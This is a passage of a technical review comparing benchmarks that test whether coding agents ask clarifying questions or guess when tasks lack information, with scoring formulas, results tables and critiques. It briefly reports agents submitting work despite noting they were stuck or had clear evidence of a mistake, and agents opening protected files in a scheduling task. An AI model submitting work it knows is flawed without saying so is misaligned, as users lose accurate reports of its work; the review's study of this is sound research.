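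*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) only deletes text. Two doctoral students removed one to three pieces of information from each of 419 problems. For each deletion, they wrote down the question an agent should ask and took the answer from the deleted text. In one problem, the program has to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

It is difficult to delete information from a problem without leaving the answer elsewhere in the text. Fang and colleagues report a failure in which the deleted sentence said that a stack of cards never runs out. The remaining text described a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, so the agent could have worked this out. In another failure, the deleted text was an example of a shortest palindrome, but the problem still asked for the shortest one. In both cases the model misread the remaining text and should not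 have needed to ask a question. The original problems are also public, so a model may have memorized the missing sentence during training.

During the test, the model either writes the program or asks one question. An LLM judge compares the question with the list. If it matches, the model gets the stored answer. Otherwise, the model is told that this point is not ambiguous. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by giving each task two reference programs, one for each way of resolving the ambiguity. Running code can then show whether a method has found the point where the programs differ, but somebody has to write both programs, so the benchmark is much smaller.

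### Coverage and turns

The simplest score is coverage, the share of listed gaps that the agent asks about. *ClarEval* measures coverage for the agent's first reply and for the whole conversation. It also reports the average turn in which the agent resolved a missing condition, but this average leaves out conditions the agent never resolved. An agent that resolves one condition out of five in the first turn and then stops averages 1.0, while an agent that resolves all five in the second turn averages 2.0 and looks slower.

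*ClarEval* corrects this with a combined score. Each condition scores 1/log₂(t + 1) if the agent resolves it in turn t and 0 if it never does, and the combined score is the average over all conditions. The first agent then gets 0.2 and the second 0.63. The number of turns is still a rough measure of the user's effort, since a message with five questions counts the same as a message with one.

Fang and colleagues use a similar discount in their turn-discounted key question rate, or TKQR. If hᵢ is 1 when the i-th question matches a new item on the list and 0 otherwise, n is the number of questions asked and K the number of gaps, then:

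TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to n] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to min(n, K)]

Because of the upper limit of the second sum, an agent can score higher by asking fewer good questions. If a task has three gaps and the agent asks one good question and stops, both sums equal 1 and the agent gets a perfect score. If it asks one useless question and then all three good ones, it gets only 0.73.

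A second score, optimal round adherence (ORA), is meant to catch agents that stop too soon or ask too much:

ORA = exp(−(n − m)² / 2σ²), where m = K + 1 and σ ≈ 0.425m

The agent that stopped after one of three questions scores 0.21. But m includes the final round, in which the model writes the program, while n counts only questions. As printed, the formula therefore gives the highest score for asking one question too many. An agent that asks exactly the right question about a single gap scores 0.5.

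Neither benchmark measures whether a question's benefit outweighs its burden. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *One More Turn, Less Regret* with RegretBench, which tests assistants on ambiguous factual questions and product searches. A conversation earns 1 point if the assistant identifies what the user meant, with deductions for the length of the assistant's messages and for useless questions. They compare this score with that of a planning program that knows the possible meanings. However, the length deduction depends only on what the assistant writes, so it is small for a short question even if the user needs ten minutes to answer.

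### Good coders and good questioners

Fang and colleagues tested six models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The tasks contained 1.65 gaps on average.

| Model | Complete tasks solved | Incomplete tasks solved, asking allowed | TKQR | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 50.0% | 34.3% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
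| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 0.29 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 0.22 | 1.26 |

GPT-4o was the weakest coder but had about the same questioning score as GPT-5, the strongest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved many more complete tasks than GPT-4o and asked far fewer questions. Six models are too few to rule out a link between the two skills, but a good coding score doesn't guarantee good questions. No model did well when a task had several missing details. On tasks with two missing details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

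Extended reasoning made Claude slightly better at complete tasks but slightly less likely to ask questions, and its score on incomplete tasks fell by four points. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Longer reasoning may lead a model to settle on one interpretation of the request.

*ClarEval* reports much better questioning, with each of the eleven agents covering 77–87% of the key points in its first reply. The tests probably explain this difference, since *ClarEval* encourages agents to ask and a missing goal is hard to overlook. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of these problems before clarification and 89.0% after, a far bigger gap than deleting one or two details causes.

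The agents' results varied much more over the whole conversation. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. GPT-5 recovered 75% in the Codex coding harness but only 40% in Aider's. *ClarEval* concludes that strong coders often lack the skill to ask efficiently, but its main results don't compare coding scores with questioning scores, and GPT5-Coder recovered the most missing conditions in the fewest turns. The table from Fang and colleagues is therefore better evidence that a model can have one skill without the other.

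### Nothing to look up

In the puzzles and short programs, the model sees the whole problem, and a careful reader can tell from the text that something is missing. Ta and colleagues discarded questions whose ambiguity was not visible from the wording. In Ask2Decide, by contrast, the records look complete, but searching them won't reveal that vehicle 1 has a new deadline. In all of these tests, the agent cannot find the missing fact by looking around before it asks. Fang and colleagues left out agents that inspect code and run tests so they could isolate how the models themselves ask.

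Besides guessing or asking, a coding agent in a real project can read the code, run the tests or look through earlier work. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* tests one such source, the same user's previous sessions, which may already show what that user means by a vague phrase. Investigating takes little of the user's time and can change p considerably. For example, finding the three attempts in the upload function might raise p from 60% to 95%, and the question would no longer be worth 3 minutes. Investigating can also uncover a contradiction that wasn't visible in the request, and some gaps appear only once the work is under way.

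## Coding tasks with information removed

Researchers take a coding task with a complete description and working tests, then remove information from the description. This lets them measure how much the missing information hurts an agent's performance in a real project, and how much answering its questions helps. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real software issues. A first version was released in February 2025, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

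### One issue in three versions

An issue is a bug report or request filed with a software project. The 500 issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from 12 Python projects. Annotators had already checked that each description contains enough to work from, and the verifier runs tests that a correct fix must pass. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-4o to shorten each description so that a reader would understand the general problem but a coding agent could not solve it. One shortened issue describes a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 while a similar method handles it, without naming either.

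Each agent, running in the OpenHands harness, attempted the issues under three conditions:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask anything.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the shortened issue, and can't ask anything.
- Ask: the agent gets the shortened issue and can question a simulated user up to three times.

GPT-4o simulates the user. It has the original issue, the discussion and a list of the files that need changing, and it replies "I don't have that information" to any question they don't answer. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method was failing, the simulated user replied that it was `Header.fromstring`.

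The code, tests and agent stay the same, so the drop in score from full to hidden is the effect of removing the information, and the rise from hidden to ask is the effect of being able to get it back. Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoided issues that were vague to begin with because those have no verified complete version to compare with. But the instructions in the ask condition also tell the agent that the user is holding back details, which might make it more careful even without an answer. The simulated user also knows which files to change, while an agent in the full condition has to find them, so the full score isn't a strict upper limit. The comparison also can't show how often real requests have such gaps.

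### What the answers recovered

For the main comparison, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, because otherwise they started work on most issues without asking any. Qwen 3 Coder needed an extra step in which it could only write questions. With questions required, all six models did significantly better than in the hidden condition, with relative gains of up to 74%.

No model reached its full score. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. A full score includes everything an agent can solve without asking, so these percentages don't show how much of the loss the answers recovered.

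The results for Sonnet 4 should be treated with some caution. It searched the code so thoroughly in the hidden condition that its runs became expensive, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested it on only 100 of the 500 issues. They also report its score in the ask condition as 41.8%, but their breakdown by question type implies about 62%.

Being able to ask questions didn't reduce the number of steps the agents took. Sonnet 4 averaged 65 steps in the hidden condition and 75 when it could ask, and Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 in both.

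### Agents rarely ask by default

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking optional. Each agent got either the complete or the shortened version of an issue, and should have asked only about the shortened one. The researchers tried three instructions. The neutral one was to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one was to check carefully for missing details first, and the strong one stated that success depended on having every detail. An agent that always asked, or never did, would be right 50% of the time.

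| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the two Sonnet models told the versions apart well, and each did best under a different instruction. Under the neutral instruction, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues and Sonnet 3.5 about 81%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama asked about more than 90% of both versions under either of the stronger instructions. DeepSeek-V2 asked about fewer of the shortened issues when encouraged to ask, missing 31% under the neutral instruction and 94% under the strong one.

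Even 89% may overstate how well Sonnet 4 detects gaps. The shortened issues are brief and abstract, while the originals are full of code and error messages, so an agent could score well by asking whenever a request is short. It might then miss a single missing fact in a long, detailed request. On the other hand, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three steps, reasoning that models rarely recovered if they hadn't engaged by then. An agent that read the code first and asked later would get no credit.

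### Asking about behaviour and asking for files

The agents asked mainly about behaviour, such as which input fails or what the program should do instead, and about location. Haiku, for example, asked where in the project a certain class was and got the file path. Agents can find files by searching, so they seldom need to ask about location. The table shows how often each agent got file locations from the user, and how many issues it solved with and without them.

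| Model | Got file locations | Solved without them | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The models that were weakest at coding asked for locations most often. Five of the six models solved a larger share of issues when they had the locations, but the models chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty. The 22-point difference for Sonnet 3.5 is also based on fewer than 50 issues. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations. In its trajectories, it received a path from the user and then searched the code for the same file anyway.

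More questions did not mean better results. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they obtained about the same amount of new information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task's text. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute Sonnet's efficiency to exploring the code before asking. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know. Llama asked only 2.6 questions per issue, and many were too general to help, such as whether workarounds existed.

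### Three objections to the shortened issues

One obvious objection is that real users did not write these requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real issues that annotators had judged underspecified, and found that the real ones had more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences, so they usually give the agent more information. They reply that some real issues are just as bare. One, for the mathematics library SymPy, contains little more than a request for text-based printing of "singularity functions". This example does not show that such issues are typical. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also added the developers' discussion to the full condition to widen the gap in knowledge, so the measured loss is larger than shortening alone would cause.

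Models may also have memorized the issues, which have been public for years along with their fixes. In the hidden condition, Qwen 3 Coder was given an issue about two-digit years. It recalled several technical standards and correctly concluded that the program's cutoff at 70 was wrong. Such memory raises the hidden score, because a model that remembers the fix hardly needs the description, and it makes asking look less useful than it would be on private code. The problem has probably grown, since *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best result on the original benchmark rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% by September 2026.

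The third objection is that the simulated user is unrealistic, because people who report a bug seldom know which files need changing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues included the list of files to compare how models use the same piece of information, not to imitate real users. They chose file paths because these are useful on every issue and easy to track. The choice probably matters little for the Sonnet models, which seldom asked for locations.

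### Taking out one or two facts

Shortening removes many details at once, so nobody can tell which one caused a failure. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed only one or two facts from each task. They took tasks from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software issues; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and MCP-Atlas, in which agents use many outside tools. They sorted the facts into four kinds:

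- Goal: what to produce. A payroll task no longer tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings.
- Constraint: the rules to follow. A request for the "top customers" doesn't say whether revenue or number of orders decides.
- Input: where the data is. The agent should use "the latest dataset", but the user hasn't said which one or where it is.
- Context: background knowledge. The agent should send a report to "the team" without knowing which team.

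A language model picked out the facts and rated each from 0 to 1 on criticality (how badly a wrong value would hurt) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover it). Pu and colleagues ranked the facts by criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because only the user knows it. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder.

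They also compared deleting a fact with making it vague. In one office task, the original request is for sky-blue column headings and includes the exact colour code. After deletion, the request is just to change the headings' background colour, while the vague version specifies "a specific shade of blue". Vague wording lowered performance more than deletion did. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the office variants in at least one of three runs after deletion, compared with 19.2% when the fact was made vague.

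Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to guess confidently, while deletions may be easier to notice. In the same office task, one requirement read "Make sure all cell values are in their cells" after a deletion, which should make any reader suspicious. Figures from *ClarEval*, listed in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), are consistent with this. In those figures, 6.7% of the short programs were correct after vague wording, compared with about 10% after an omission. But the finished benchmark from Pu and colleagues uses only deletion, so it doesn't test vague wording, the harder case.

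### Sorting the gaps by trial runs

Some deletions do no harm because the agent can work out the missing fact. Pu and colleagues therefore had agents attempt each variant three times without help, and sorted the variants by the results. Of the 285 variants in the finished benchmark, all three runs failed in 121, at least one run succeeded but the runs ended differently in 94, and all three runs succeeded in 70. Pu and colleagues also discarded variants that had turned into a different but valid task. For example, if a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, an agent that lists every user has completed the new task.

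Trial runs are a better guide to what is critical than a language model's opinion, but three runs are very few. An agent that succeeds on a variant 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three runs in a row, which would put the variant in the group where agents supposedly always fail. Even a variant that the agent solves 63% of the time would be put there one time in twenty. With ten runs, the chance of mislabelling the 30% variant falls to about 3% (0.7¹⁰). The opposite mistake is also common, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 27% chance of failing at least one of three runs.

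Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 SWE-Bench Pro variants labelled as certain failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. GPT-5.2 also solved all of the other 69 variants. It would have exactly these scores if the labels had been based on its own runs.

When GPT-5.2 could ask questions, it solved 71% of those 31 variants and still solved all the others. Its whole improvement on SWE-Bench Pro therefore came from variants it had just failed three times. If its real chance of solving one of them was 30% per run, at least one of three new runs would succeed 66% of the time, even without questions. A second round without questions would show how much of the improvement was luck.

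The labels were more reliable on MCP-Atlas. Without asking questions, none of the five models solved more than 14% of the tasks labeled as certain failures. When they asked, they solved roughly half to three quarters, and the increase was too large in every model to be explained by luck.

### How much a question was worth

The next table gives pass@3 scores averaged over the models. The last column gives the share of the gap between the hidden and full scores that the models recovered by asking questions.

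| Tasks | Full | Hidden | Ask | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |

On MCP-Atlas, three of the five models have a full score of 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models had solved. New runs would probably include a few failures, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. The type of missing fact also mattered. Without asking clarifying questions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the MCP-Atlas variants that lacked background context but only 37–42% of those that lacked a goal, a constraint or an input.

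The models differed greatly in how often they asked:

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | MCP-Atlas: gain | MCP-Atlas: gain per question | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 points | 0.07 | 81% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31 points | 0.15 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 points | 0.17 | 11% | 0 points |
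| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 points | 0.16 | 12% | 4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 points | 0.15 | 0% | −1 point |

The gain per question is the improvement in percentage points divided by the number of questions asked across all runs. On MCP-Atlas, which has 100 variants, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and solved 32 more variants, or about one for every six questions. GPT-5.2 also solved 32 more variants but asked about 14 questions for each.

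Small gains in the ask condition may not come from asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score for partly completed work was 7 points higher in that condition. The gains on TheAgentCompany were no larger, at 4–7 points.

Pu and colleagues also had an LLM judge look for faults in the runs where an agent asked a question. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs, compared with 8–22% for the other models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of asking too little, at 31%. These figures exclude runs without any question, so they understate how often the Gemini models should have asked and didn't.

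Agents can ask fewer questions when told the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With the busy executive, it asked 124 questions on MCP-Atlas instead of 266, and its gain in partial credit was 16.7 points instead of 25.6. In all these tests, the instructions warned the agent that the task might lack critical information, so the results don't show how often agents ask by default.

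### A second agent that watches for gaps

An agent may fail to detect missing information while it is fixing code. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to follow the work and look for missing information while the main agent searched and edited the code. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified issues with information removed, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness. The two agents together solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

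According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of tasks in the hidden condition and 70.4% in the full condition. The single agent recovered 6.4 of the 15.6 points lost, or 41%, which brought it to 87% of the full-condition score. The pair recovered 94% of the points lost.

The pair asked about 69% of the issues, with about three questions on each. It solved 76.9% of the issues it didn't ask about, almost the same as the 77.6% solved in the hidden condition, so it lost very little by not asking. It solved 66% of the issues it did ask about, and these figures imply a rate of about 44% on the same issues in the hidden condition. With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the pair asked about 87% of the issues, with nearly nine questions on each, and had the same overall score of 69.4%.

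The pair also asked its questions earlier than the single agent did. It asked 42% of them early in the work and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it might already have built on a wrong guess. It is less clear why the second agent helps. It may be better placed to notice gaps, or the pair may simply do more thinking and asking.

In experiments reported in *CONTRA* (2026), an agent of this kind often missed necessary questions on the short programs of ClarifyCodeBench. A method that first collected many possible questions and then filtered them did better with all four models. However, these programs come without a project to explore, which gives the watching agent much less to observe.

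### The same model in another harness

In the tests by Pu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas and 79% on TheAgentCompany, but in only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. Both the tasks and the harnesses differed between these benchmarks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two by running five models in each of four harnesses on the same 48 tasks, which range from repairing software to scheduling meetings. Each task has a complete version and six defective ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

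Averaged over the defective versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of runs. In Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw, the same models asked in only 8.5–10.7% of runs. These models date from 2026 and are newer than those in *Ambig-SWE*, but they still usually didn't ask.

Huang and colleagues report that the rate of asking questions varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than between models (3.9 points). NullClaw accounts for most of the variation between harnesses, and the other three are within about two points of each other. The result therefore shows that a harness can have a large effect, but not that it usually matters more than the model. Huang and colleagues also ran Codex in non-interactive mode with approvals switched off, so a developer using it interactively may get more questions.

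Nobody answered the questions in this test, so the benefit of asking is an estimate. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded, and F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete task, the estimated result of a run is:

(1 − C) × J + C × F

A run in which the agent asks a question therefore gets the score that the agent would normally achieve with complete information. This assumes that the user's reply supplies everything missing, which is generous when the agent asked about only one of several gaps.

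Even so, the estimated success rate stays far below the 76.5% for complete tasks. With the goal missing, it rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. One of these tasks originally asked for the number of lines in a file, and the defective version names the file but doesn't say what to do with it. A gain this size suggests that agents asked for clarification in only about a third of the runs without a goal.

With the constraints missing, the agents finished the work 77.5% of the time but never succeeded, because every finished run broke a rule they hadn't seen. Being able to ask would raise success to only 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked. The test is harsh here. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids the agent to open certain protected files. The defective version drops the ban and invites the agent to use any such material that "appears useful", but the verifier still counts opening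 the files as a violation. An agent that opens them gets its three meeting slots and no sign that anything is wrong.

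## Scoring when and what a coding agent asks

HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, scores the agent's questions as well as its finished work. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent will notice most of the gaps in them only after it has started work.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them software issues from SWE-Bench Pro and half database questions from BIRD, which the agent answers by writing a query. Trained annotators put three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in all, by editing the request, the code or the database. About 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. One task is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines quick. Another involves "countries in the Middle East", a region whose boundaries different users would draw differently. In a contradictory request, the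 user wants statistics on northern California schools but names southern ones.

A blocker must be impossible to guess, which rules out missing details that have common defaults. Trinh and colleagues give "3 retries" as an example of such a default, so the missing number of attempts in the download function would not have qualified. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

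To check that finding the blockers requires exploration, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the ask tool, but no access to the database or its documentation. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% with that access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request. The check covered only one model and only the database tasks, but it suggests that a test like *Ambig-SWE*, which counted only questions in the first three steps, would miss many useful questions on tasks of this kind.

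An older open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers the questions. It compares each question with the registered blockers and returns the stored answer if one matches, or "irrelevant question" if none does. A question gets at most one stored answer, and a question that is too broad gets none. Every agent therefore gets the same facts in the same form, but a sensible question about something the annotators hadn't listed counts as irrelevant.

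The answerer also rejects some good questions. It accepted 91% of those that human labelers marked as valid. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers 69% of the time (0.91⁴). Otherwise, it would have to rephrase a question, which would lower its score.

### The Ask-F1 score

Ask-F1 combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions / questions asked

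recall = blockers resolved / blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that asks one question, resolves one blocker and stops has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. Its score is more than twice as high, though it resolves a quarter as many blockers, and both agents would fail the task. The formula does not include the harm done by a wrong guess or an interruption, and the basic rule for asking depends on both.

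Trinh and colleagues say that the formula prevents agents from raising their scores by asking a large number of questions, but as printed it does this only for irrelevant questions and rewards repeats of relevant ones. An agent that resolves two of four blockers with four questions scores 50%. If it asks about those two blockers six more times in new words, eight of its ten questions are relevant and its score rises to 62%. The published averages imply that almost no such repeats were counted, so either the agents seldom made them or the scoring program already excludes them.

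### Results by domain

All models ran in the SWE-agent harness, with a prompt to ask when they couldn't find something in the environment. The full and ask columns give pass@3.

| Tasks | Model | Full | Ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
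| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

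(The text of the paper puts the best ask scores at 38% and 12%, but its complete list of ten models agrees with the figures above.)

Models with a higher Ask-F1 did not always solve more tasks. On software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most. It asked 4.7 questions per task, and most were irrelevant. Irrelevant questions lower Ask-F1 but don't stop an agent from writing correct code.

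Trinh and colleagues think gaps are harder to notice in software because agents fall back on common engineering practice. The gap is easier to notice when a database request asks for "overcrowded" schools without defining the term. GPT-5.5, which they tested later, doesn't fit this pattern. It resolved 55% of the software blockers and 52% of the database blockers, and solved 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks.

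### Habits of the model families

The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task and mostly failed by acting on a wrong assumption. When the task was to find mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task but only 2.7 per software task, and many of its database questions were too broad to get an answer. Claude explored the longest, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, and often failed to run the query it needed.

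In a summary of *HiL-Bench* on Scale's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) emphasize that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Claude wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. According to the full paper, this was 9 of 20 runs with such failures on database tasks, all without the ask tool, so Claude had nobody to ask. With the tool, the same category (submitting despite clear evidence of a mistake) covered 8 of 20 alignment failures for Claude, 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. These counts are too small, and the rates too similar, to establish that the habit is specific to one model family.

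### How much of the fall is judgement?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance from the full condition to the ask condition is caused by poor judgement about when to ask, not a lack of ability. The full condition shows that the models can usually do the work once they have the answers. But the filtering guarantees that an agent that doesn't ask will fail, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the rule that every blocker must be resolved.

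Suppose an agent has the same chance r of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others. It resolves all four with probability r⁴. For r = 35%, about Claude's recall on software, that is only 1.5% of runs. If the agent also passes whenever it has all four answers, then:

expected pass@3 = 1 − (1 − r⁴)³

For Claude on database tasks, with r = 61.2%, this estimate gives 36%, and the observed score was 39.3%. For Gemini on software tasks, it gives 5%, and the observed score was 5.3%. The estimate is far too low for GPT-5.4 on database tasks, giving less than 1% when the model solved 17.3%. GPT-5.4 probably resolved everything in a few tasks and nothing in most others.

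So Claude's fall from 90.7% to 39.3% is about what we would expect from an agent that resolves six blockers in ten. If each task had contained only one blocker, the same agent would have resolved it in at least one of three runs 94% of the time. Missing four blockers in ten is still a weakness, but the pass rate makes it look much larger than it is. Some of those misses may also come from the answerer, which rejects broad questions and some valid ones.

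Similar arithmetic probably explains part of the results on SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark set in a simulated software company. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the requirements for a task are spread across about six simulated colleagues, whom the agent has to question. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed almost two thirds of the individual tests but completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 tasks.

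### Newer models and other harnesses

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. In December 2026, the leaderboard kept by Trinh and colleagues had Muse Wonder 1.0 first at 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. The margins of error exceed ±4 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. By the formula above, a score of 80% requires an agent to resolve only about 80% of the blockers in each run.

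Part of the rise comes from something other than better models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% over both domains in the paper and now has 38.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 20% to 35.3%, while GPT-5.4 stayed just under 10%. Some change in the set-up must have helped certain models more than others. A gap between complete and incomplete tasks remains in any case. Claude Opus 5 scores 57.0% on HiL-Bench, but Scale Labs lists it at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose tasks are fully specified. (It ran in a different harness there.)

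An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics* reports tests in commercial harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, which have their own ask tools. Tuning the agent's written instructions raised pass@3 from 7% to 53% in Codex, but only from 3% to 15% in Claude Code. The 46-point gain in Codex is hard to reconcile with Trinh and colleagues' description of poor help-seeking as a flaw of the models themselves.

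### When the answer arrives

If many gaps appear only during the work, the agent will get some answers late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of this delay. They took 84 tasks with missing information from Pu and colleagues' set and switched off the ask tool. At a chosen point, they inserted a user message with the missing fact, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

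They first counted how many actions each model needed with full information, then sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The scores are again pass@3, averaged over the models:

| Tasks and missing fact | Hidden | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
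| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but after 30% most of the benefit was gone. In one of these tasks the user wanted a spreadsheet file, and by 90% every model had finished the job in the wrong format. Learning where to find the data helped less, but the benefit lasted somewhat longer, perhaps because agents can search for the data in the meantime.

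Gulati and colleagues' coding results contradict their summary's claim that an answer in the second half of the work is worse than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers left every score in the table 12 to 25 points above the hidden condition. A coding agent can usually go back and rewrite a function, and the tests run only at the end. On MCP-Atlas, the lowest late score was 25%, against 33% in the hidden condition, a difference of about two of 28 combinations of model and task.

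The coding figures have weaknesses too. Some tasks took only one action with full information, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. This makes timing look less important than it is. The groups are also small, and several early answers gave better results than full information, probably by chance.

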